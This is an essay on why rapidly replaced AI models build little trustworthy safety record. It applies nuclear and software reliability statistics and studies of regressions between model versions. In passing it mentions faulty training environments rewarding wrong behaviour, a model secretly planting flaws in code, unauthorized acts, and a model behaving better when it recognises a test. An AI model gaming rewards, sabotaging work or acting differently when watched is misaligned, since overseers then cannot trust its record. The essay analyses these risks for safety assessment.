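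Training a new base model is a larger change still. OpenAI did this for GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and the model's loss fell to 0.876. GPT-4.5 had a better base than o3 but scored only 137 on the index. Its training was the bigger change from GPT-4o, but it gained only 10 points on the index, compared with 22 for o3. Kaplan uses GPT-4.5 in *Measuring model capabilities* to show why a limit on pretraining loss alone could restrict the wrong model.

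A new architecture or way of operating can change a model's role altogether. Leading companies publish little about their architectures, so outsiders can date new ways of operating more easily than new architectures. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, reasoned at length before it answered. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra could direct many subordinate agents on a long task. Willison (2026) quotes a tester, Theo Browne, who asked it to make a new level for a video game. After two hours, it stopped to ask him which of two obscurely named video files one of its agents should write to. Browne found that it managed its agents well but asked questions no user could have answered. A test made up of single questions and answers would not reveal this fault.

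These changes are hard to rank by size. The step from GPT-4o to o1 apparently involved only new post-training, but it introduced a new way of operating. Someone deciding how much old evidence to keep would need to know both what the developer changed in training and what people now use the model to do.

### Changes around an unchanged model

A model's weights can stay the same while much of how it is deployed changes. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, every organization using GPT-Live through the API could have it make outgoing phone calls starting November 2, 2026. Earlier records of how the model handled incoming calls would not show how it behaves when it calls strangers.

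Developers also change settings and tools. The version of Anthropic's API dated October 21, 2026, no longer accepts three settings that affected how randomly a model chose its words. OpenAI scheduled several tools to close on November 30, including one for building agents and one for evaluating models. It told customers to move their tests to another product, so they may have had to rebuild those tests just when they needed them to compare an old model with its replacement.

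Users also change what they do with a model. Someone who finds that a model writes reliable short programs may start giving it whole projects, and its failure rate can rise even though the model is the same. This is an example of distribution shift, a systematic difference between the situations in which a system was tested and those in which people use it. A reactor's job hardly changes over its life, so a year of operation is better evidence about the next year for a reactor than for a language model, even one that is never replaced.

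### Is every model a new design?

The general architecture usually carries over from one generation to the next, as do most of the training process, the staff, the tests and the written specification of how the model should behave. The developer can rerun its tests on each new model, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.4 in early 2026, and see whether the results have improved.

Records of use, a form of operating experience, can also carry over from one model to the next. Before releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI tried estimating how often it would behave in ways relevant to safety, using conversations that were broadly representative of recent use of GPT-5.2, with details identifying the users removed. This is more realistic than using invented questions, but it will still miss new uses, since people didn't ask GPT-5.2 for things they knew it couldn't do.

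Faults can carry over in the same way. According to 机器之心, Kaplan said Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks and scoring rules used in training. A badly designed scoring rule can reward the wrong behavior, and Anthropic has linked some recent alignment incidents to faulty environments. A developer that reuses a faulty environment to train the next model may reproduce the fault in the new weights.

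So developers do not design each new model from scratch. The closest nuclear comparison is a reactor series derived from an earlier one. France's 1,330-megawatt reactors had four cooling loops and its 900-megawatt reactors had three, but both were pressurized-water reactors that built on Westinghouse designs. Engineers could list what had changed and work out which earlier findings still applied.

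AI developers can make a similar list of changes to the training process, but not of the resulting changes in the model. New post-training can alter weights throughout a model, and a new base model replaces all of them. Nobody can yet compare two sets of weights the way an engineer compares two drawings and tell which behaviors have stayed the same. Although the training process is partly standardized, the model can change in ways that only tests or use will reveal, so developers need experiments to find out whether one model's behavior predicts the next one's.

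How new a model seems also depends on which part of training matters most. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most AI methods use the intelligence produced when a model learns to predict a huge amount of text. On this view, the base model is the design, and many releases are revisions of it. The figures for o3 support the opposite view, because post-training accounted for most of its advantage over GPT-4o. For safety, it is probably prudent to treat both stages as part of the design, since pretraining supplies abilities and post-training affects how the model uses them.

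Early American reactors grew from 500 to 1,000 megawatts, but in 2026 a new base model was less likely to be just a larger version of the last. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, often far fewer. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms. If so, successive models differ more in method than in size, and there is less reason to expect them to fail in the same ways.

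### Is turnover speeding up?

Companies release models much more often than they did in 2024, though the pace may have levelled off. Almost 15 months passed between the releases of Claude Opus 3 and Opus 4. The earliest retirement dates Anthropic gives for its newer models fall a year after release, so the gaps between those dates match the gaps between releases. From Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to Opus 5.5 in September 2026, Anthropic released six versions of Opus, 60 days apart on average. The gaps were 73, 70, 42, 57 and 60 days, so the pace did not increase steadily.

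It is less clear whether models are being retired sooner. The 2025 Claude models in the table lasted about a year, compared with 20 and 22 months for the two earlier ones. But the table includes only models with a retirement date, so it leaves out recent ones that may last longer. Anthropic could have retired Opus 4.5 as early as November 24, 2026, but still lists it as active.

The top-scoring AI model changes more often than any one company replaces its models. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, lists nine models that set a record on its index between March 31, 2025, and March 5, 2026, with each record lasting six weeks on average. Some of the improvements were too small to mean much. For example, OpenAI's o3-pro beat o3 by less than half a point, well within the uncertainty of either score.

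How much models change matters as well as how often they are released. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis (Cotra and Denain, 2026), examined OpenAI's record of pretraining loss for 13 models, all tested on a fixed sample of the company's own code. It found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. A drop from 0.90 to 0.76 would take more than six years at the old rate and less than 11 months at the new one.

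Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, OpenAI's base models improved little while its products improved a lot. thezvi (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 had roughly the same loss as GPT-4, which was almost three years older. The base models began improving again with GPT-5.3 in February 2026, so an argument that OpenAI's models were revisions of one base would have been much stronger in 2025 than it is now.

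The sevenfold figure may be a poor guide to the future. thezvi notes that OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of text, that the figures may not fully correct for the different ways models divide text into tokens, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artifact of measurement. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, gives a simpler explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then got it working around March 2026 with a model code-named Spud, which benefited from all the research done in the meantime. In that case, the sudden improvement was mostly delayed progress, and the average since GPT-4 in March 2023, about 0.04 a year, may be a better guide than either of METR's rates.

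Anthropic's figures give this explanation some support. Its loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.02 a year. It then fell to 0.237 for Fable 5.2 in November, at almost the same annual rate. Including an unreleased November model with a loss of 0.225 doubles the later rate, which is still far short of a sevenfold acceleration. The two companies' losses are on different scales, so only changes within each company are informative.

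Measures of ability also show a smaller, earlier acceleration. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tested four measures and found strong evidence of faster progress in three. In those three, models that reason before answering improved two to three times as fast as others. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, the commenter nostalgebraist argues that each company sped up once, by a factor of about two, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic adopted the same kind of training later. If this is right, people who see two successive accelerations of the whole industry are counting one development twice.

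According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR hypothesizes that pretraining loss and ability could diverge because models may differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers, which loss does not capture. METR says its note on this has had less review than its usual research.

There is good evidence that turnover has sped up since 2024, but weaker evidence that it will keep speeding up. Companies may also choose to slow down. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. His essay appeared three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive,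 Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Anthropic took six weeks to get from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, and it can still release new models trained on its existing bases during the delay.

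## What failure-free experience proves about a system and about its replacement

Rapid replacement gives an AI model little time to build a record of safe use, but even a long record without failures proves less than it seems to, including for machines that never change. Part of the old system's record can count as evidence for its replacement, and statisticians have worked out how much.

### The 3/T rule

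Suppose a machine fails at random, at a constant rate of r failures a year. The chance that it runs for T years without failing is e^(−rT), where e is about 2.718. A machine that fails once a century on average has a 37 percent chance of running for a century without failing. A century without a failure is therefore weak evidence that the average rate is lower than one failure a century.

To find out what a quiet record does show, an engineer can ask how high the rate could be before such a record became surprising. The usual cut-off is a 5 percent chance:

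e^(−rT) = 0.05

rT = ln 20 ≈ 3

r ≈ 3/T

If a machine has run for a time T without failing, an engineer can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below 3/T, because at any higher rate it would have failed at least once more than 95 percent of the time. For 99 percent confidence, the bound is 4.6/T. The same rule works for tests, so 1,000 tests without a failure give a 95 percent bound of about 3 failures per 1,000 tests.

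To show that core damage happens less than once in 100,000 reactor-years, a reactor owner would need about 300,000 reactor-years without an accident. The IAEA total of 20,551 is about 7 percent of that, and today's fleet would take more than 700 years to accumulate 300,000. Even showing a rate below once in 10,000 reactor-years would take 30,000 reactor-years, which is also more than the world has.

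The real record also includes accidents, and their number depends on the definition. The World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors* counts three major accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, or about one per 6,850 reactor-years. Three reactors had severe accidents at Fukushima, so counting reactors instead of events gives five, or one per 4,100. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* counts ten events in which a core melted, or one per 1,900 reactor-years, but notes that most happened in the industry's early years and many at experimental reactors. Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, gave the highest figure. He told the US Senate that the rate could be as high as one per 1,400 reactor-years, depending on the definition of core damage, according to WISE International's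 *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*.

The count of three suits the formula best because it treats Fukushima as one event. The formula assumes that failures are independent, and one tsunami caused all three Fukushima accidents. If the true average had been one accident in 100,000 reactor-years, the chance of three or more in 20,551 reactor-years would have been about one in 800, so the historical average was almost certainly worse. Today's plants may be much safer, since owners and regulators changed a great deal after each accident, but the plants haven't run long enough to prove it.

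Operating experience can refute an optimistic estimate within decades, but confirming one would take centuries. The nuclear industry therefore relies on risk calculations built from the failure rates of pumps, valves and operators, whose failures are common enough to count.

### Littlewood and Strigini on very high reliability

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked how to show that a computer system meets extreme dependability requirements. Civil aircraft, for example, were required to have less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation, or about 114,000 years. This requirement is less absurd than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

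They used Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with prior beliefs about the failure rate and updates them as evidence comes in. Take an observer who begins by treating every possible rate as equally plausible. If a system has run for t hours without failing, this observer should put the chance that it runs for another s hours at:

t / (t + s)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is only an even chance of another 1,000. The observer would have to watch the system run for a billion hours without a failure before there was an even chance of it surviving another billion. These starting beliefs also give 3/T as the 95 percent bound, so the Bayesian calculation agrees with the simpler one.

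Someone with more favourable prior beliefs needs less testing, but then most of their confidence comes from those beliefs and not from the test. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, a system must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, and it has passed a test of 1,000 hours. They describe an observer for whom this test would be just enough. That observer already put the chance at 46 percent before the test, so 1,000 hours of perfect operation added only four percentage points.

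Finding and fixing faults doesn't solve the problem. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up early, and the rest take longer and longer to find. After 40 failures in one command and control system, the total test time was 22 times the average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also add a new fault, and the only sure way to find out is to run the system for a long time again.

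The British nuclear industry avoided needing such reliable software. According to Littlewood and Strigini, its guidelines did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed better protection had to get it from separate safety systems.

### The same calculation for an AI model

AI models get far more use than any reactor protection system. Suppose, for illustration, that a model handles 100 million requests a day for 180 days, or 18 billion in total. Nobody would expect it to handle them all without a mistake, so "failure" has to mean something narrower, such as a serious unauthorized act. If there are no such failures, the rule of three gives a 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate of 3 in 18 billion, or one failure in 6 billion requests.

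Heavy use gives strong evidence about a single request but no extra assurance about the next six months, which matter more if one failure could be catastrophic. It increases the number of chances to fail by as much as it increases the evidence, so it cannot fully replace long use. If the model stays equally popular, it will handle another 18 billion requests in the next 180 days, and a failure rate of one in 6 billion would then produce three failures. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer with no prior opinion who has seen six months without a failure should expect only an even chance of another six. The chance would be the same if the model had handled 18,000 requests instead of 18 billion, provided that its use continued at the same pace.

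The tiny bound also depends on several assumptions, including that future requests resemble past ones. Suppose that only one request in a million gave the model access to a computer system it could damage. The model would then have handled 18,000 such requests, and the bound for them is one failure in 6,000. If people later give the model such access routinely, the bound of one in 6 billion will no longer apply.

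The outcomes must also be independent. Suppose requests come in groups of 1,000, so alike that the model fails on all of them or none. Its 18 billion requests are then only as much evidence as 18 million independent ones, and the bound for each group is one in 6 million. Something like this happened at Hugging Face, where one unusual situation led to hundreds of failures at once.

In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) give several reasons why failures cluster. A self-driving car may meet a sudden change in conditions and make one mistake after another, or a first failure may corrupt a program's internal state and make the next more likely. They found that in some cases a record with no failures justifies less confidence than a record with a few. This is probably because a few scattered failures suggest independence, while an unbroken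 run of successes could also come from a system that will fail repeatedly once conditions change. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) report that even small departures from independence can make a significant difference.

The bound also assumes that people notice every failure. A melted reactor core is hard to overlook for long, but a user may never find out that a model has planted a flaw in a program. If people notice only one failure in 100, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from one in 6 billion to one in 60 million. If nobody knows what share of failures people notice, the record gives no bound.

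Finally, the system has to stay the same. A model's settings, tools and safeguards often change while it is in service, so its record may cover several slightly different systems. When the developer replaces the model, the count goes back to zero unless someone has a good argument for carrying part of it over.

### What a replacement can inherit

One such argument is that the developer's earlier products were all good. Littlewood and Strigini worked out how far this goes for an observer who starts with no opinion about the developer's methods. After n successes in n attempts, the chance that the next attempt also succeeds is:

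(n + 1) / (n + 2)

If ten successive models have all been safe enough, the chance that the eleventh will be too is 11 in 12, or about 92 percent, which leaves a 1 in 12 chance that it won't be. Littlewood and Strigini thought even this estimate was probably optimistic, because it assumes that all the products are alike in the ways that matter, and nobody had a convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

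Engineers in other fields often build trust in a system by improving one weak part at a time. They keep each version in use long enough to collect a convincing record, and they understand how the parts affect one another. AI developers can't easily do this, because new training can change weights throughout a model.

A better argument compares the new system with the particular one it replaces. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) considered cases such as a nuclear plant replacing its emergency shutdown system. They measured reliability by the probability of failure on demand, the chance that a system fails on any one occasion when it is needed. The assessor then makes a no-worse claim, stating with a given confidence that the new system is no more likely to fail on demand than the old one.

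Suppose that the old system's probability of failure on demand is known to be p, and that the assessor's confidence in the no-worse claim is c. If the claim is true, the new system fails with a probability of at most p. If the claim is false, the assessor has no idea how bad the new system is, so the cautious assumption is that it fails every time. The new system's expected probability of failure is therefore at most:

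c × p + (1 − c) × 1 = 1 − (1 − p)c

If an old system fails once in 100,000 demands and an assessor is 99 percent confident that its replacement is no worse, the two terms are 0.99 × 0.00001, or 0.0000099, and 0.01 × 1, or 0.01. Their sum is about 0.01, roughly a thousand times the old system's probability of failure, and almost all of it comes from the 1 percent of doubt.

A better old system would hardly lower the bound, which would still be about 0.01 if that system failed once in a million demands instead of once in 100,000. To get the bound down to 2 in 100,000, twice the original failure probability, the assessor would need to be about 99.999 percent confident that the new system is no worse than the old one. Until someone tests the new system, the value of an excellent old record therefore depends mostly on the strength of the argument connecting the two systems.

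### Adding tests of the new system

The bound of 0.01 is very pessimistic because it comes from imagining a system that fails every time, which a single test would expose. Littlewood and colleagues therefore worked out what happens when the new system passes n tests representative of real use.

They used a method called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence can justify and then looks for the worst case that fits them. Here the worst case has just two possibilities, which is why the assessor's starting beliefs are called a two-point prior. With probability c, the new system fails exactly as often as the old one, with probability p. With probability 1 − c, it fails with some higher probability z. After n tests without a failure, its expected probability of failure is:

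[c × p × (1 − p)ⁿ + (1 − c) × z × (1 − z)ⁿ] / [c × (1 − p)ⁿ + (1 − c) × (1 − z)ⁿ]

The assessor chooses the z that makes this as large as possible. If z is very high, the system would almost certainly have failed a test, and if z is very low, the system is nearly as good as the old one. The worst value lies in between, at a little more than 1/n.

For 1,000 tests, with p at 0.00001 and c at 0.99, the worst z is about 0.00101. The calculation then goes as follows.

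- A system as good as the old one has a 99.0 percent chance of passing all 1,000 tests. Multiplying by c gives a weight of 0.980.
- A system that fails with probability z has a 36.3 percent chance of passing them. Multiplying by 1 − c gives a weight of 0.00363.
- The top of the formula is 0.980 × 0.00001 + 0.00363 × 0.00101, or about 0.0000135.
- The bottom is 0.980 + 0.00363, or about 0.984.

Dividing gives 0.0000137. The tests have cut the bound by a factor of about 730, and doubt about the no-worse claim now accounts for only just over a quarter of the bound.

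An assessor who ignored the old system and began by treating every failure probability as equally plausible would expect, from the same tests alone, that the new one would fail about once in 1,000 demands, a rate about 70 times the combined figure. The table shows how the bound changes with the assessor's confidence and the number of tests, for an old system that fails once in 100,000 demands.

| Confidence in the no-worse claim | Bound before testing | After 1,000 tests without failure | After 10,000 tests without failure |
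|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.00029 | 0.000038 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.000049 | 0.000014 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.000014 | 0.0000104 |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 0.0000104 | 0.0000100 |

An assessor who is 90 percent confident needs about ten times as many tests as one who is 99 percent confident to reach the same bound. This is encouraging for AI developers, who can run thousands of tests quickly, provided the tests represent how people will use the model.

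More tests can't push the bound below 0.00001, because the assessor knows only that the new system is probably no worse than the old one, so it could be exactly as bad. Littlewood and colleagues show that the assessor can lower the bound further with evidence that the old system might be much better than p, or might have no faults at all. Some protection software may be simple enough for that to be plausible, but it is hard to imagine anyone making the same claim about a large language model.

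The calculation also treats p as known. If the assessor has a further 1 percent of doubt about whether the old system is that good, the two doubts add up in the worst case, and the bound before testing rises to about 0.02. After 1,000 tests it falls to about 0.000017. The stricter version of the 3/T rule requires about 460,000 demands without a failure for 99 percent confidence that a system fails less than once in 100,000 demands. A popular AI model could reach that number in minutes, but a rare kind of request might not come up that often before the model is replaced.

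### Why the old record makes a poor starting point

Littlewood and colleagues proved that one shortcut for assessing a new system can be too optimistic. An assessor who is completely certain that the new system is no worse than the old one applies the existing beliefs about the old system to the new one, then updates them with the new tests. This looks cautious because any difference between the systems must favor the new one.

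Suppose the old system fails either once in 100 demands or once in 100,000, and the assessor considers these equally likely. The new system passes 1,000 tests. If the assessor has transferred the old beliefs unchanged to the new system, the tests practically rule out the higher failure rate, since a system that fails once in 100 demands would almost never pass all 1,000. The expected probability of failure per demand falls to about 0.00001.

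But a replacement for a bad system can be better than its predecessor and still be unreliable. If the old system failed once in 100 demands, the new one might fail once in 800. It would be no worse than the old system, as the assessor believes, and would have about a 28 percent chance of passing all the tests. Allowing for this possibility raises the expected probability of failure to 0.00029, about 28 times the figure from the shortcut.

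The shortcut is wrong because it assumes the new system can have only the failure probabilities that the assessor had considered for the old one. Tests can easily expose a very bad system but are much less likely to expose a mediocre one. The gap between the cautious figure and the shortcut's is smaller when the assessor's beliefs about the old system are spread more smoothly. In one of Littlewood and colleagues' examples, after 100,000 tests without a failure, the cautious figure is still about three times the shortcut's.

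An AI developer could easily make this mistake. A team might know that a new model improves on its predecessor, treat the predecessor's good record as a safe starting estimate, and then run some tests. Even if the team is right about the improvement, it could still expect too few failures.

### Different kinds of improvement claim

In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) extended the method from expected failure probabilities to confidence bounds, such as 95 percent confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 demands. They also looked more closely at what people mean when they call one system an improvement on another.

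Engineers can replace a system with a new one built using better methods. Better methods produce better systems on average, but this particular system could be unusually poor, or the old one unusually good. Engineers can also keep the old system and add an independent safety monitor. If the monitor works as intended, the combined system can fail only in situations where the old one would also have failed. The improvement then holds however good the old system was, apart from a small chance that the monitor itself causes trouble. The nearest AI equivalent is an extra safeguard around an unchanged model. A newly trained model is closer to a system rebuilt with better methods, since it may fail in situations that its predecessor handled well.

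The mathematics also covers a system that stays the same but moves to a new setting. Littlewood and colleagues mention the guidance equipment of the Ariane 4 rocket, which engineers reused in Ariane 5 because they wrongly believed the new rocket would be no harder on it. When an AI developer replaces a model and customers give the new one harder work, both the system and its setting change. A claim that the new model is no worse than the old one under the old conditions would then cover only the change of model.

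Salako and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has driven safely in one city and is about to start in another. The company wants to be 95 percent confident that the car has less than one fatal event per 100 million miles. The 3/T rule would require 300 million miles without a fatal event. But the company is already 90 percent confident that the car is at least 100 times safer than the target, which reduces the requirement to about 75.5 million miles, even without any record from the first city.

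Safe miles in the first city reduce the requirement further only if the record is neither too short nor too long. With a short record, the cautious calculation requires slightly more driving in the second city than if the company had ignored the first. A longer record can help a great deal. If the company is 95 percent confident that the second city is no more dangerous than the first, the most useful record is about 500 million miles. Beyond that, more safe driving in the first city eventually increases the miles needed in the second, without limit.

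The reason is that the company hasn't ruled out the strange possibility that a car which is extremely safe in the first city is just slightly too dangerous in the second. A longer record in the first city makes it more likely that the car is extremely safe there, so this possibility gets more weight in the worst case. Salako and colleagues expect readers to object that experience doesn't support such a belief. They agree, but none of the company's stated beliefs rules it out, so the company would have to look for evidence that does.

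Such evidence should be fairly easy to find for cars in two similar cities, but it may be harder to find for AI models. A developer could train a model so heavily for one kind of work that it became excellent at that work and worse at others. A perfect record in that work would then be misleading about how the model would perform elsewhere.

### When the old system has failed

All these calculations assume a failure-free record, but a developer often replaces a model partly to correct failures. Salako and Muhammad point to earlier work by Littlewood and Wright showing that it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume that the fix made no difference than to restart the count after the fix and ignore everything that happened before.

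In one example, an assessor wants a 99 percent chance that a program will handle its next 46 demands correctly. If the assessor starts by treating every failure probability as equally plausible, 4,602 demands without a failure are enough. One failure raises the total to 9,229, and two raise it to 13,855. Salako and Muhammad also tried much weaker starting beliefs and took the worst case consistent with them. In one version, the program needed 46,861 demands with no failures, 52,320 with one and 75,760 with two.

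Keeping the old failures in the count may be unfair to a developer who has found and removed their exact cause. But the developer needs evidence that the repair worked and caused no new problems. Correcting a trained model can affect behavior far from the original fault, so this evidence has to come mostly from tests.

### What an AI developer would need

How useful the old record is for an AI model depends mainly on whether the developer has a defensible value for c and tests that resemble real use.

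Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case in which anyone had put a number on c, although people often argue informally that a new system is no worse than the old one. They suggest that c should be above 50 percent for a bug fix, because a fix is more likely to improve a program than to make it worse. Adding safety checks to an existing system may justify a much higher value. They suggest that statistics on how often similar changes have gone wrong could also help in estimating c.

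Under the formula for successive products, an observer with no prior opinion would need to see 98 replacements in a row that were no worse than their predecessors to justify a c of 99 percent. At Anthropic's recent average of 60 days between versions of Opus, that would take about 16 years. The observer would also need to know that each replacement was no worse, which is very hard to establish when failures are so rare that neither model may have had one. A high c therefore has to rest on evidence that one model's behavior predicts the next model's.

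Good tests can make up for a modest c, as the table shows, but only if they resemble real use. Salako and colleagues explain that engineers can still deliberately include more hard cases than real use does, because a system that does well in a harsher setting should do at least as well in an easier one. This works only if the system treats each kind of request the same way in a test as in real use, so the argument fails for a model that behaves better because it recognizes a test.

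Gaps in the tests are just as serious. Suppose the tests leave out a kind of request that makes up 1 percent of real use, and the developer is again 99 percent confident that the new model is no worse than one that fails once in 100,000 requests. If the developer is wrong, the new model could at worst fail on every request of the missing kind and handle all the others, so it would pass every test. Given the 1 percent chance of this, the model's expected probability of failure would be about 0.00011, eight times the bound for fully representative tests. Running a million more tests of the same kind would not lower this figure. The developer would have to add the missing requests to the tests or find better evidence that the new model is no worse.

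## Whether one model's behavior predicts the next one's

A claim that a new model is no worse than the old one can refer to its average ability, its success on particular tasks, or its conduct, such as whether it is honest and stays within its instructions. The record supports this claim fairly well for average ability but poorly for conduct. A developer who shows that a model has improved on average therefore hasn't shown that it will behave as well as its predecessor.

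### Forecasting average capability

Developers forecast a model's pretraining loss with scaling laws, formulas that relate loss to the computation used in training. A common form is:

loss = L₀ + a × C^(−b)

C is the amount of computation, and L₀, a and b are constants that researchers fit to small models. L₀ is the loss that would remain however much computation they used. In the best-known success, OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. It also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems. But on one reasoning task, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones, and GPT-4 reversed the trend.

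A scaling law works best when the developer keeps the same training method and only makes the model bigger. Outsiders seldom know the method or the amount of computation, so they usually extend a trend over time, with mixed results. Extrapolating from Anthropic's losses through April 2026 gives 0.238 for November, almost exactly what Claude Fable 5.2 scored. Extrapolating from OpenAI's losses through early 2026 gives about 0.88 for November, far above GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761.

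Even an accurate forecast of loss can miss a large change in ability. It would have missed the change in o3, because o3 gained most of its advantage over GPT-4o in post-training.

Scores on a new test can be even harder to forecast. When ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test with unfamiliar interactive environments, came out in March 2026, people could solve all of it and leading models scored under 1 percent. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup. Someone who had seen only the March scores would have had almost no basis for predicting that result.

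A score can jump like this even if the model has been improving steadily. Suppose a task takes ten steps and a model has to get all of them right. A model that gets each step right 60 percent of the time will finish the task 0.6 percent of the time (0.6¹⁰). At 96.5 percent per step, it will finish 70 percent of the time. The score barely rises until the model gets nearly every step right.

Scores also depend on the test setup. ARC Prize, the organization behind the test, verified a run in which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent using software adapted to OpenAI's models. The 30-point difference between its two scores comes from the setup, so an old model's score can't be compared directly with a new one's if their setups differed.

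The errors in these forecasts were mostly about the size of the improvement. The forecasts were much more reliable about its direction, which is enough to predict that the next model will be no worse. One exception is GPT-4.5, which scored below the older o1 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. But o1 reasoned at length before answering and GPT-4.5 did not, so GPT-4.5 was not really o1's successor. It seems reasonable to be 90 to 95 percent confident that a developer's next main model will do no worse than its last on a broad average of many tests.

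High confidence that the next model will be more capable can weaken the case that it is safe, because an argument that relied on what the old model couldn't do may not hold for the new one.

### Negative flips

A better model can still fail questions that its predecessor answered correctly. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), by Yan and colleagues, calls these negative flips and defines the negative flip rate as their share of all the questions. A positive flip is the reverse, a question that only the new model gets right. The two determine the change in the average:

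new accuracy − old accuracy = positive flips − negative flips

Suppose an old model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly and the new one answers 720. The new model might have gained 20 questions and lost none, or gained 100 and lost 80. Its score is 720 either way, but a customer who depended on some of the 80 lost answers would notice.

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) gives examples from an upgrade of Qwen, a family of Chinese models with downloadable weights. One question concerns the weekly earnings of a teacher who has five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday, with 15 students in each class paying $15 each. The old model correctly answered $7,425. The new one answered $2,925, the earnings from 13 classes instead of 33, so it had apparently counted only one weekday's classes. Asked for the loudest animal on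 Earth, the old model chose the blue whale, which the test counts as correct, and the new one chose the howler monkey.

Measured rates vary a lot. In *MUSCLE* (2024), Echterhoff and colleagues found negative flips in updates to several model families, sometimes at rates above 60 percent. They found more flips when the new model was only slightly better than the old one. The high rates call for some caution because one of the tasks was summarizing conversations, and a summary's score can drop a little without the summary becoming useless.

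A language model's answers also vary from one attempt to the next, so a single wrong answer may be bad luck. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) therefore asked three OpenAI models each of 900 questions 50 times, changing only the model's name. They counted a question as reliably worse only if the success rate had dropped by at least 20 percentage points and the drop was statistically significant. To check the method, they shuffled the results between the two models being compared 1,000 times, so that any remaining difference was due to chance. At least 95 percent of these shuffles produced no reliable changes.

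| Upgrade | Test | Change in average score (points) | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
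| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Olympiad mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Every upgraded model did reliably worse than its predecessor on some questions in every test, even where the average score rose by 7.3 points. Two of the six average scores fell, so confidence about a broad average doesn't justify the same confidence about any one test.

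These rates are probably higher than most users would see. Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models were neither nearly perfect nor hopeless, because a question that every model always gets right can't show a change. Several widely used tests had too few questions that could show a change to qualify.

When a model answers a question correctly, that is still good evidence that its successor will too. GPT-5.4 answered 63.4 percent of the 500 knowledge questions correctly, and GPT-5.5 answered 65.7 percent. If the two models' successes were unrelated, GPT-5.5 would fail 34.3 percent of the questions GPT-5.4 got right, or about 109. Xu and Wu compared one randomly chosen answer from each model to each question and found 20 such failures. This may not be because GPT-5.5 descends from GPT-5.4, since some questions are easy for any good model and models from different companies also tend to make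 the same mistakes.

Part of the apparent decline in GPT-5.6 Sol came from formatting. Its score for following instructions fell by 3.9 points when the scoring program required the exact format, but by only 0.04 points when the program allowed small differences in layout. A person reading the answers might never notice these differences, but they would cause failures for a company whose software expects an exact format, even though the new model understood the instructions about as well as the old one.

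### Finding the tasks that got worse

Most developers and customers can't ask every question 50 times. When Xu and Wu compared a single answer from each model, the old model was right and the new one wrong in only 87 of the 202 cases where the new model did reliably worse on a question. In another ten, the new model appeared to do better. A customer who tries each task once on the new model will therefore miss more than half of the real losses.

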